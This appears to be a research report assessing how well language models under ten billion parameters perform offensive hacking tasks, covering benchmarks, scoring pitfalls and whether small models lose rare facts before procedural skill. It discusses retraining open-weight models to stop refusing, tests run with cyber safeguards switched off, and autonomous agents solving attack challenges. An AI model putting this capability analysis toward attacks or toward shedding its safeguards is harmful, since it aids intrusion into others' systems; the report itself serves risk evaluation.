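# Offensive cybersecurity performance of language models under ten billion parameters

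## Small models, hacking tasks and how they are scored

Offensive cybersecurity means breaking into computer systems by finding weaknesses in software and using them to gain access, then extending that access to other machines. Criminals and intelligence agencies do this, as do penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems before someone else does. Since 2023, researchers have tried to use language models, programs that produce text one fragment (a token) at a time, for parts of this work. Most attention has gone to the largest models, which run in data centres. In this report, a small model is a language model with fewer than ten billion parameters in total. It can run on a laptop, a single graphics card or even a phone.

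A company that hosts a model can watch for attacks and cut off a customer, but nobody can do that once a model is on the attacker's own machine. OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two downloadable models, that attackers could retrain such models to stop refusing or to do harm directly, and that it would have no way to revoke access. How worrying this is for small models depends on how much of larger models' hacking ability they keep. One argument is that they keep a good deal of it, because hacking depends less on rare memorized facts than biology does.

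### What "under ten billion" counts

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they determine how the model turns input into output. A dense model, the simplest design, uses all its parameters for every token, so a single count describes it. Other designs have more than one count, and one count can be below ten billion while another is above it.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. GPT-OSS-20b, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, has 20.9 billion parameters in total. It selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer, so it uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token, known as its active parameters. Its total is more than twice the ten-billion limit, although it has fewer active parameters than some models for phones have in total. Which count applies matters because researchers have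 also tested GPT-OSS-20b on real bugs.

Gemma 4 E4B, a model from Google DeepMind, has 8 billion parameters in total and 4.5 billion "effective" ones (the E in the name), so it is under ten billion on either count. The effective count leaves out a set of large tables, one per layer, from which the model looks up a few numbers for each token, because these lookups take very little computation.

Active and effective parameter counts indicate a model's speed fairly well, but they don't reliably indicate whether it fits on a device, because the whole model has to be in memory. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 3.8 billion active parameters, fewer than E4B's effective count, but Google says it needs 14.4 GB of memory in a compressed format in which E4B needs 4.5 GB. The ten-billion limit in this report therefore applies to total parameters, and results from larger models are labelled.

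### Which devices hold a small model

The memory arithmetic is short. Developers usually publish models with 16 bits per parameter, and eight bits make a byte:

- 8 billion parameters × 16 bits = 128 billion bits = 16 GB
- 8 billion parameters × 4 bits = 32 billion bits = 4 GB

Quantizing a model from 16 bits to 4 rounds every parameter to a coarser value, which usually reduces quality somewhat. Google estimates that E4B needs 17.9 GB of memory at 16 bits and 4.5 GB at 4 bits, including some overhead. These estimates exclude the memory needed for the text the model is working on, which increases as the text gets longer. Hacking sessions can produce a lot of text, since every command returns output for the model to read.

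At 16 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly a 24 GB graphics card or a laptop with 32 GB of memory. At 4 bits, it fits on an 8 GB graphics card, an ordinary laptop or a high-end phone. Google also offers a mobile version of E4B that stores parts of the model at 2 bits and needs 2.5 GB of memory.

GPT-OSS-20b is also a borderline case for running on a phone. OpenAI stores most of its parameters at 4.25 bits each, so the file is 12.8 GiB (about 13.7 GB), and says the model needs 16 GB of memory. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*, counted a "powerful phone" among the devices that could run it. A phone with 16 GB would have a little over 2 GB left for everything else, so a laptop is more realistic.

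### Further training, distillation and the harness

A model "as released" is one that testers use as the developer published it. Security training means training that model further on security texts, worked solutions or live exercises. Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the token-by-token predictions of a larger "teacher". In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) used distillation to turn a general 4-billion-parameter model into a security specialist with about 222 hours of graphics-card time, which costs a few hundred dollars to rent.

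A harness is the software that lets a model run commands, read the output and try again. Without one, a model can only suggest commands for a person to type. The choice of harness affects scores a great deal. In *Cyber Model Arena*, a benchmark run by the cloud-security company Wiz, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (a large model) solved 42% of tasks in a bare loop with a single command-line tool and 59.3% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. This 17-point gap is a good reason to distrust small differences between models that ran in different harnesses.

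### Three kinds of task

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a security puzzle that the player solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) lists the usual types, including cryptography, forensics, attacks on websites and privilege escalation (going from an ordinary account on a machine to full control of it). Each puzzle is designed to have a solution, and recovering the flag shows that the player has found it.

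Finding a vulnerability means locating a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. There may be no flaw to find, and a false alarm wastes somebody's time. Exploiting a vulnerability means producing an exploit, which is input or code that uses the flaw to do what the attacker wants.

An invented example shows how these differ. A school bake sale takes orders through a web page, and the quantity box accepts negative numbers, so an order for minus three buns lowers the bill.

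To make a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, an organiser cuts the program down to twenty lines, keeps the flaw, and awards a flag to anyone who gets a negative bill. A model can solve the challenge by trying unusual values until the flag appears.

In a vulnerability-finding task, the model gets all 2,000 lines of the real program and isn't told whether they contain a flaw. It has to pick out the faulty quantity box from dozens of harmless oddities, and trying odd values in a toy version does little to prepare it for that.

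In an exploitation task, the model is told at the start that the quantity box accepts negative numbers, and it has to use this flaw to buy cake cheaply on the live page. The page rejects any total below zero, so the order must combine a negative number of buns with enough cake to keep the total just above zero. A model that described the flaw perfectly may never find such a combination.

Real tests show the same drop in success from finding vulnerabilities to exploiting them. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports that every 2026 model tried by the security company Forescout completed both of its vulnerability research tasks, but only half produced a simple exploit unaided, and two managed the more complex one. Some benchmarks isolate the exploit step. ExploitBench, which British and American government testers used in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI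 Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives the model the vulnerability and measures whether it can build a working exploit.

These categories overlap, since many CTFs require an exploit, but CTFs rarely require a long operation. By August 2025, OpenAI had stopped reporting results on high-school-level CTFs because they were too easy to help it assess risk, yet no model it tested could complete any of its five simulated network attacks, even when given a rough plan.

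### How a score comes about

The solve rate is the share of tasks a model completes within a stated number of attempts and steps. Allowing more attempts can by itself double this rate. If a model has a 30% chance of solving any given task in one attempt, its chance of failing three times in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so a tester who counts the best of three attempts will report a solve rate of about 66%.

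That figure assumes the 30% applies evenly to every task. If the model always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, extra attempts add nothing. Real models fall somewhere in between:

| How a 30% average arises | One attempt | Best of 3 | Best of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% chance on every task | 30% | 66% | 99% |
| 60% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 30% | 47% | 50% |
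| Certain success on 30% of tasks, none on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Converting a best-of-three score into a single-attempt score therefore requires the results for each task. OpenAI runs each CTF sixteen times and reports a best-of-twelve score. Under the usual formula, a challenge that the model solves in only one of the sixteen runs earns 75% credit, because twelve runs drawn at random from the sixteen have a 75% chance of including the successful one.

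Best-of-several and single-attempt scores are both valid. Mayoral-Vilches accepts best-of-several scores as upper bounds for judging risk, but objects to comparing them with single-attempt scores. An attacker running a small model on a laptop pays only for electricity to retry, and in a CTF, finding the flag confirms that an attempt worked. The benefit of retrying is much less clear for bug reports, because someone has to check each one. On a live network, every failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice the attack.

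Limits on steps and time work in a similar way. In the papers that Happe and Cito reviewed, step limits ranged from 15 to 60 and time limits from ten minutes to 48 hours. About half the papers gave no limit. Mayoral-Vilches allowed five steps and one attempt. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that large models' performance rose log-linearly with the computation allowed per attempt. Each doubling of computation produced about the same gain, and AISI saw no plateau.

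Hints raise scores less visibly. Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from real CTF competitions, has a guided mode that splits each challenge into a series of questions. In Mayoral-Vilches's runs, the model received the correct answer after each question, so a failure at one step did not block the next. Happe and Cito point out that this guidance changes the performance it is supposed to measure. The guided score is still informative for a small model, whose unguided score may be zero, but it does not show that the model could have solved the whole challenge alone. One remedy is to deduct points for hints. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses a defensive exercise in which a correct answer earns points minus a penalty for each hint, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

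A model's score can also depend on the code that extracts its answers. Mayoral-Vilches ran Kolibri-1 (78 billion parameters in total, 3.5 billion active) on the 171 guided questions from Cybench. The model got 4 correct under the benchmark's standard rule, which takes the first text that looks like an answer, and 9 from the same transcripts under a rule that takes the last such line.

The largest distortion probably comes from comparing multiple-choice questions with live tasks. Guessing scores 25% on four-option questions and 50% on yes/no questions, but close to zero on a live task. In Mayoral-Vilches's tests, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, as released, scored 71% on yes/no questions about whether code was vulnerable and 7.6% on the live Cybench questions. Someone who saw only the first score would think the model fairly capable.

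Chance also affects scores. On a 40-task benchmark, a 30% solve rate from one attempt per task has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points.

### Where large models stand

Large models have improved so quickly that many older benchmarks are now too easy for them. The research institute RAND has before-and-after results on one set of challenges. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with access to leading chatbots. Nearly all participants failed the harder attack chains, with or without AI, and the benefit from AI was mostly too small to be statistically significant.

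In a later RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, instead of to human participants. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than US$20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human overseers did little beyond dealing with stalled processes.

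The models account for only part of that jump. The participants could consult a chatbot, while the models in the retest had a harness and could act on their own. The team also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left on a target. Still, every challenge was solved, so this set can't measure further improvement.

Models are also solving harder tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result reflects their capabilities rather than what a customer could get from them.

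### How little of the research covers small models

Small models have been tested far less than larger ones. Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers on hacking with language models, published up to May 2025, and found that only five had tested a small model. They counted models of up to 16 billion parameters as small, because a model that size fits in 8 GB at 4 bits per parameter. All five papers included at least one model under ten billion, so the count would be the same under this report's limit. But those were models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi-3-mini, which date from 2023 and 2024.

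The scoring in this literature also puts weak models at a disadvantage. All the papers report whether a model completed each task, but they record partial progress for only 6 of the 18 systems they describe. In the other 12, a small model that completed four steps of a five-step attack scored the same as one that never ran a useful command.

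## The argument that small models keep more cyber ability than biological ability

There are few direct tests of small models, so predictions about them are largely based on reasoning about what hacking requires and what a model loses as it gets smaller. This reasoning depends on distinguishing facts from skills.

### Facts, skills and information in view

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between information a model learned in training, which is stored in its weights (or parameters), and information in its context, the text it is working on. Information in view means anything in the context, including the instructions, any files the model has opened and the output of its commands so far.

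A model has to recall a fact from its weights if the fact isn't in its context, and its accuracy then depends partly on how often its training text mentioned the fact. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 1.4 billion parameters got only 17% of atomic numbers right for the fifth of chemical elements that appeared least often in its training text.

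A common fact is one that appears often in training text. A rare fact is a specific one that seldom appears there and that the model can't work out from the task at hand. No particular frequency separates the two.

Procedural skill is the ability to choose, carry out and correct steps using information in view. A model uses this skill when it runs a command, reads the error message and fixes its mistake. Most real tasks need both facts and skill. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders better access to AI, defines a cybersecurity capability as applying "knowledge and know-how" to reach a goal.

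*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) applies a different, older distinction, between explicit and tacit knowledge, to attackers in both biology and cyber. Tacit knowledge is expertise that people can't fully write down, and some of it is physical, like a steady hand at the laboratory bench. A language model can learn only the part that somebody wrote down, and a test of that part may really test knowledge of rare facts. For example, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) used a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge" in biology in which some answers may require finding out who wrote particular papers.

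### Four hard cases

A well-known command option is a common fact, and even a model that has lost it can usually find it in the program's help text. The loss then adds one step, provided the model checks the help text.

The behaviour of a particular software version is harder to classify. Perhaps only a changelog and two forum posts describe it, which would make it a rare fact. But if the target runs that version, the model can send it some input and see what happens. The model would therefore have to recall the behaviour in a written exam but could discover it on a live machine. However, seeing the version number doesn't reveal that the version has a known flaw, and a model that doesn't know about the flaw may never try the right input.

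To find a bug in code it has been given, a model often needs only a common fact (that unchecked input is dangerous) and the skill to trace where the input goes, because the rest of the information is in the code. Other bugs depend on how a library function behaves in an unusual case. The code for that function may be elsewhere, and then the model has the faulty line but not the information that shows why it is faulty.

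A laboratory detail that only a few papers report is the clearest example of a rare fact of the four. A model can't derive it from the question. Somebody could find it by experiment, but that takes a laboratory and perhaps weeks, while trying an input on a piece of software takes seconds. This difference is probably the best reason to expect small models to do relatively better at hacking than at biology.

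A search tool narrows the difference. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing text on weapons-related biology, and the models still did well when a test supplied a passage containing the answer. The argument is therefore strongest for a model without internet access. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool can use it without the model.

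### The argument and its sources

The argument has four steps:

1. Shrinking a model costs it rare facts before it costs it procedural skill.
2. Success at hacking depends mainly on procedural skill. The facts it requires are common, or the model can read them off the target.
3. Biological misuse depends more on rare facts.
4. So a small model keeps a larger share of a large model's cyber ability than of its biological ability.

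Nobody seems to have published all four steps as a single argument, but each premise has some support. Jin and colleagues found that shrinking a model hurt its factual recall well before it hurt its use of information in context, and proposed that models lose facts first. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) suggested that this is because facts are harder to compress than code and so take up more parameters.

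In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that cyber capability "doesn't scale smoothly with model size". Fort's evidence came from the security company AISLE, where small, cheap models reproduced much of the analysis of bugs that Anthropic had used to showcase its large model Mythos. AISLE's *System Over Model* adds the condition that the models be "given the right code and context", which someone has to supply. A reply, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, objects that the prompts told the models which code to read and what kind of flaw to look for. Recognising a flaw with that help is much easier than finding it unaided.

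*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) supports the argument in a different way. Amazon's large model clearly improved on security questions, but Amazon saw no matching gain in the model's ability to carry out attacks.

For biology, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific and engineering knowledge comes from a small subset of training documents. Anthropic reduced its models' harmful knowledge by filtering their training text, without otherwise degrading their capabilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering could limit offensive hacking, which is closely tied to defensive skill. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a study of marking dangerous text in training data, needed an extra set of harmless security text for its cyber experiment but not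 for its biology experiment, because ordinary security knowledge is so close to the hazardous kind. That fits the idea that hackers mostly use common facts, although two texts can be close in subject without both being common.

The paper by Wallace and colleagues comes closest to making the whole argument. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They expected web browsing to help in biology because it had in OpenAI's earlier work. In CTFs, browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time, and most failures came from general problems such as poor time management. But GPT-OSS-120b has more than a hundred billion parameters, and the team wasn't studying how abilities change as a model gets smaller.

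### What would refute it

The claim that rare facts go first would fail if models of different sizes, trained on the same text, lost procedural skill just as quickly. It could also be true of single steps and misleading about whole tasks. Suppose a large model gets each step right 99% of the time and a small one 95%. On a single step, the small model keeps 96% of the large model's success rate. Over 20 steps with no chance to correct a mistake, the results are:

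- Large model: 0.99²⁰ = 82%
- Small model: 0.95²⁰ = 36%

The small model now keeps only 44%. Correcting mistakes along the way would narrow the gap, unless the small model is also worse at correcting them.

The claim about hacking would be seriously weakened if reference notes or a search tool greatly raised small models' solve rates, since that would mean a lack of facts had been limiting them. There are reasons to think this could happen. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that security covers fields as different as compiler design and network architecture, and that no human is expert in all of them, so broad knowledge may help. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that security tasks call for specialised tools that most existing agents haven't learnt to use. Using an unusual tool will require knowing some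 rare facts.

Kimi K3, a large downloadable model, complicates the argument because it does well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's developer may have trained it mostly on another model's answers about general knowledge and programming. If general skill carried over easily to hacking, the gap between its general and exploit results should be smaller.

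The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that records of stalled attacks don't show whether the model lacked a cyber skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. Most cyber evaluations test isolated skills, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so small models could keep more cyber ability than biological ability on those tests but not in a complete attack.

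The biological premise would be false if the hard part of biological misuse were also procedural. There is some evidence that it is. The model that Wallace and colleagues trained did well on written questions but stayed below human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even after extra training. And if the main obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill, a large model can't supply that either, so making the model smaller would change little.

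### Measuring the share a model keeps

Testing the conclusion requires a measure of how much a small model keeps. Retention compares its score with that of a large reference model on the same test, after subtracting what guessing would earn:

retention = (small score − guessing) / (large score − guessing)

A retention of 100% means the small model matches the large one, and 0% means it does no better than guessing. Without subtracting the chance score, a small model that guessed at random on a four-option test would appear to retain 29% of the ability of a large model that scored 85% (25 / 85).

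All the scores in this example are invented:

| Test | Guessing | Large model | Small model | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, four-option questions | 25% | 85% | 55% | 30 / 60 = 50% |
| Cybersecurity, four-option questions | 25% | 75% | 60% | 35 / 50 = 70% |
| CTF challenges | 0% | 60% | 12% | 12 / 60 = 20% |

On the two multiple-choice tests, the small model keeps 70% of the larger model's cyber score and 50% of its biology score. If CTFs replace the cyber questions, the cyber figure falls to 20%, although neither model has changed.

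The second comparison is unfair because it uses a quiz for biology and hands-on work for cyber. A fair version would use practical exercises in both fields. If the large model scored 40% on the biology exercise and the small one scored 4%, the small model would retain 10% of the large model's score, and retention would again be higher in cyber.

Real tests show the same sensitivity to format. When O'Brien and colleagues compared two ways of suppressing dangerous biological knowledge, one did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and the other on questions that didn't present the options side by side.

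The guessing score is also less certain than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology section of WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark that also covers cybersecurity and chemistry. If the guessing score in the invented biology test were 46%, retention would drop from 50% to 23% (9 / 39).

Retention also depends on the choice of large model. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that Zephyr-7B, a small model, scored 43.1% on WMDP's cybersecurity section, 18.1 points above guessing. Against a large model that scored 60%, retention would be 52%, and against one that scored 80% it would be 33%. Retention can therefore fall from one year to the next only because large models have improved. On a test that large models have already mastered, their scores can't rise any further, so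 small models appear to catch up even if they are falling behind on harder work.

### A larger share is not the same as a greater danger

Retention is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much harm a model could help someone do. Suppose that, on a common scale of usefulness to an attacker, a large model scored 10 for cyber ability and 100 for biological ability. A small model that kept 70% of the first and 20% of the second would score 7 in cyber and 20 in biology, so biology would still be the more dangerous field despite its lower retention.

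Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, judge danger by what a model can do, who might use it, where they use it and how well society can absorb the harm. They pay particular attention to bottleneck capabilities, which most directly determine whether a given harm is possible. A small model could keep 90% of a large model's score and still lack the bottleneck capability, or keep 20% and supply the one capability an attacker was missing. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* uses a ladder to make a similar point. Every attacker starts with some of the rungs and AI adds others, so the same model can matter a great deal to one attacker and hardly at all to another.

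Tse and colleagues think models well below the frontier need only light measures, such as simplified evaluation. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, is much more worried about models under 30 billion parameters, but for reasons that have little to do with facts and skills. Puri estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns, and found that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. Writing a convincing phishing email takes far less ability than solving a hard CTF, so a small model could have low retention on CTFs and still be useful to a fraudster. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can carry out such campaigns successfully.

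## What a language model loses first when it shrinks

Jin and colleagues found early evidence in 2023 that a language model loses rare facts before procedural skill when it shrinks. The models they used are now old and had up to 33 billion parameters.

### Recall against information in the prompt

Jin and colleagues shrank models in two ways. One was pruning, which deletes a share of a finished model's weights. The other was to replace a model with a smaller one that its developer had trained separately. They then gave the models four kinds of task, which depend less and less on memory:

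- **Closed-book questions.** The model gets a trivia question and nothing else, so it has to recall the answer.
- **Open-book questions.** The prompt also contains a passage with the answer.
- **Overriding questions.** The passage gives a made-up answer that contradicts the real one, so a model that relies on memory gets it wrong.
- **Learning from examples.** The prompt lists 32 groups of four numbers, each with a label that follows a hidden rule, and the model has to label a new group.

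The overriding questions are needed because a model could otherwise pass the open-book test by ignoring the passage and recalling the answer. For each task, Jin and colleagues measured how many weights they could delete before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value (for example, from 60% to 57%).

| Task | Share of weights they could delete |
| --- | --- |
| Closed-book questions | 30–40% |
| Open-book questions | 50–60% |
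| Overriding questions | 70% |
| Learning from examples | 60–70% |

Separately trained models showed the same pattern. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters reduced accuracy on closed-book questions by more than 5%, while accuracy on open-book questions fell by no more than 5% even at 6.7 billion. The often-quoted 30% threshold comes from the pruning tests. The step from 30 to 13 billion is a 57% cut, so it can't show at what point recall began to decline.

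Jin and colleagues conjectured that each independent fact takes up some parameters of its own, while one small shared mechanism can handle many tasks that use the prompt. But their tasks were short, and no model had to choose an action, look at the result and adjust its approach, which is most of what procedural skill means in hacking. The experiment is therefore good evidence about reading and using a prompt, but it provides little evidence about longer work.

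### Why code and facts favour different model sizes

Roberts and colleagues came at the question from the other end, by training models from scratch. A developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text, because the computation needed is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Their smallest budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, pays for either of these:

- 100 million parameters and 10 billion tokens
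- 200 million parameters and 5 billion tokens

Developers usually pick the model size that gives the lowest error on validation text, which is general text kept out of training. Roberts and colleagues call a skill capacity-hungry if it does best with a larger model than this, and data-hungry if it does best with a smaller model and more text.

Researchers trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters with nine different amounts of training compute. For each amount, they plotted error against model size, fitted a curve and took its lowest point as the best size. They did this for knowledge questions and for code, using 19 datasets, and held some of the datasets back to confirm the results from the others. With the same compute, the best model for knowledge questions was larger than the best model for code, which was trained on more data.

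At the smallest budget, knowledge still needed more parameters than code when factual text and code made up equal shares of the training text. The researchers tested this because about 58% of the original text was rich in facts and only 20% was code, which could have explained the difference. They varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to 84%. A larger share of either raised the best model size for that skill.

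The apparent best size also depended on the choice of validation text. Roberts and colleagues tried three public collections, and the error on each followed either the knowledge results or the code results, never a mixture. With the usual training text, switching between collections changed the apparent best size by more than 30% at the smallest budget and more than 10% at the three largest. With some other training mixes, the difference was almost 50%. The labels "capacity-hungry" and "data-hungry" therefore depend on which validation text is used. The gap between knowledge and code is more reliable, because the researchers measured each skill's best size directly.

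Extra training text can make up for a small model's missing parameters better in code than in factual knowledge. However, the code score measured only the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, and nobody ran the programs. Benchmarks covering several programming languages also seemed to need larger models than Python-only benchmarks did, perhaps because small models can't compress the less common languages well. An attacker using a small model may hit the same limit with an unusual language.

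### How many facts fit in a parameter

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) puts a number on the space that facts need. In controlled experiments, models stored at most about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, where a bit is the information in one yes/no choice. Other research, which Li (2026) cites in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, arrived at about 3.6 bits. For a model with 4 billion parameters, these figures give:

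- 4 billion × 2 bits = 8 billion bits, or 1 GB
- 4 billion × 3.6 bits = 14.4 billion bits, or 1.8 GB

The number of facts this amounts to depends on how many bits each fact takes. Li estimates that the founding year of an institution takes about 9 bits, because there are roughly 500 plausible years and 2⁹ = 512. Storing which institution the year belongs to takes more bits. If we assume, for scale, that a complete fact takes 100 bits, the lower figure would allow 80 million facts.

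Real 4-billion-parameter models fail on many facts that are in Wikipedia, even though their capacity seems ample. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that 14 billion bits would hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, and a model of this size has room for over half that many bits.

The main reason is probably repetition. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model stores more facts as it sees them repeatedly, levelling off only after about 1,000 passes. A rare fact may appear only a handful of times in the training text. Facts also share the parameters with grammar and skills, and low-quality training text reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. The 2-bit figure held when the researchers compressed models to 8 bits per parameter, but it may not hold for the 4-bit versions people run on phones.

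### Facts, code and mathematics in current families

Li measured what models recall, using questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The table shows five of the tiers for Qwen3.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 397-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts. Retention is calculated with the score from guessing set to zero.

| Example from the tier | 0.8B | 9B | 397B | Retention of the 9B model |
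| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of Norway | 46% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 42% | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| Year of the Battle of Hastings | 10% | 68% | 92% | 74% |
| Research field of the computer scientist Peter Druschel | 0% | 28% | 82% | 34% |
| Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 0% | 8% | 49% | 16% |

The 9-billion-parameter model keeps nearly all the common facts and loses most of the obscure ones. Part of this drop comes from how Li sorted the questions, which was by which models could answer them. Four of the six models used were older Qwen models. The Druschel tier, for example, consists of questions that a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model got right and a 32-billion-parameter one got wrong.

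Mistral's models were not used in the sorting, so they make a fairer check. The decline still appears in them, but it is gentler. The 8-billion-parameter model keeps 71% of the 123-billion-parameter model's score in the Hastings tier, 49% in the Druschel tier and 32% in the Eliot tier.

Li also found that total parameters predict a mixture-of-experts model's recall better than active parameters do, explaining 67% of the variation between models compared with 41%. This is another reason to count total parameters when judging what a small model can remember.

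Developers have learnt to fit much more reasoning into a small model, but not more facts. Among 100 downloadable models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual recall at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Over a similar period, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

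*Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found serious faults in the first version of Li's paper. The scoring rule contradicted the paper's text, and Sturb and LawrenceC judged 131 of the 1,400 questions to be ambiguous or wrong. Li told them that AI agents had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days. These faults greatly weakened Li's estimates of the undisclosed sizes of commercial models, but the flat trend in recall held in every check Sturb and LawrenceC ran, including comparisons among models from the same developer or the same family. Li has since changed the scoring and removed 89 questions.

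The same pattern appears within the Gemma family. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, the average score on Li's questions rose only from 46.5% to 47.0%. Scores rose from 29.1% to 80.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and from 20.8% to 89.2% on AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition. Some of that improvement comes from reasoning before answering, which the older model didn't do in these tests.

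All of these comparisons are between newer and older models. Comparing Gemma 4 E4B (8 billion parameters in total) with Gemma 4 31B would more directly test the premise, which is about small and large models. Li didn't test Gemma 4 E4B, but its predecessor, Gemma 3n E4B, can stand in for it on the fact questions because recall at a given size has barely changed.

| Test | 31B | E4B | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
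| Facts, *Enigma Variations* tier | 99% | 88% (Gemma 3n) | 89% |
| MMLU-Pro, ten-option exam questions | 85.2% | 69.4% | 79% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 80.0% | 52.0% | 65% |
| Tau2, multi-step tool use | 76.9% | 42.2% | 55% |
| Facts, Hastings tier | 68% | 34% (Gemma 3n) | 50% |
| AIME 2026, mathematics | 89.2% | 42.5% | 48% |
| Facts, Druschel tier | 34% | 9% (Gemma 3n) | 26% |

Facts and skills are mixed together in this ranking. The small model keeps more of the large model's programming than of its obscure facts, as the premise predicts, but less of its mathematics and tool use than of its common facts. Difficulty seems to matter as much as the distinction between facts and skills, since small models lose hard procedures as well as obscure facts. The premise is therefore safe only when it compares obscure facts with fairly easy skills.

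### Long tasks multiply small errors

Tool use may suffer because it takes many steps. The earlier 20-step example follows a general formula: if a model completes each step with probability *p* and can't correct mistakes, its chance of completing *t* steps is *pᵗ*. For 30 steps:

- 99% reliability per step: 0.99³⁰ = 74%
- 95% reliability per step: 0.95³⁰ = 21%

The weaker model's retention drops from 44% over 20 steps to 29%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can get before success drops to a given level. Success falls below 50% at 69 steps when the per-step success rate is 99%, and at 14 steps when it is 95%.

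Sinha and colleagues then tested whether size matters when a task requires no recall and no planning. The prompt listed common five-letter words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Apart from the two 4-billion-parameter models, every Qwen3 and Gemma 3 model they tried was almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns, and smaller models failed sooner. Larger models also lasted longer when they were allowed to reason before answering.

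This result counts most against the premise, because the small models fell behind even when they were given the facts and the plan. Jin and colleagues saw little loss on similar tasks, probably because those tasks ended after one answer.

The formula can also overestimate performance because it assumes that reliability stays constant. Sinha and colleagues found that it fell as the task went on. When they planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards, and larger models were just as susceptible. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning never referred back to those answers, which works for sums but would work poorly in debugging, where the last error is often the best clue.

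Recovery pushes the other way. Suppose a model notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, and ignore the extra steps this takes. Its effective reliability per step becomes *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*. With *p* = 95% and *r* = 80%, that is 99%, so a small model that repairs four mistakes in five does as well as a large one that repairs none. Over 30 steps:

| Mistakes repaired | Large model (99% per step) | Small model (95% per step) | Retention |
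| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None by either | 74% | 21% | 29% |
| 80% by both | 94% | 74% | 79% |
| 80% by the large model, 40% by the small one | 94% | 40% | 43% |

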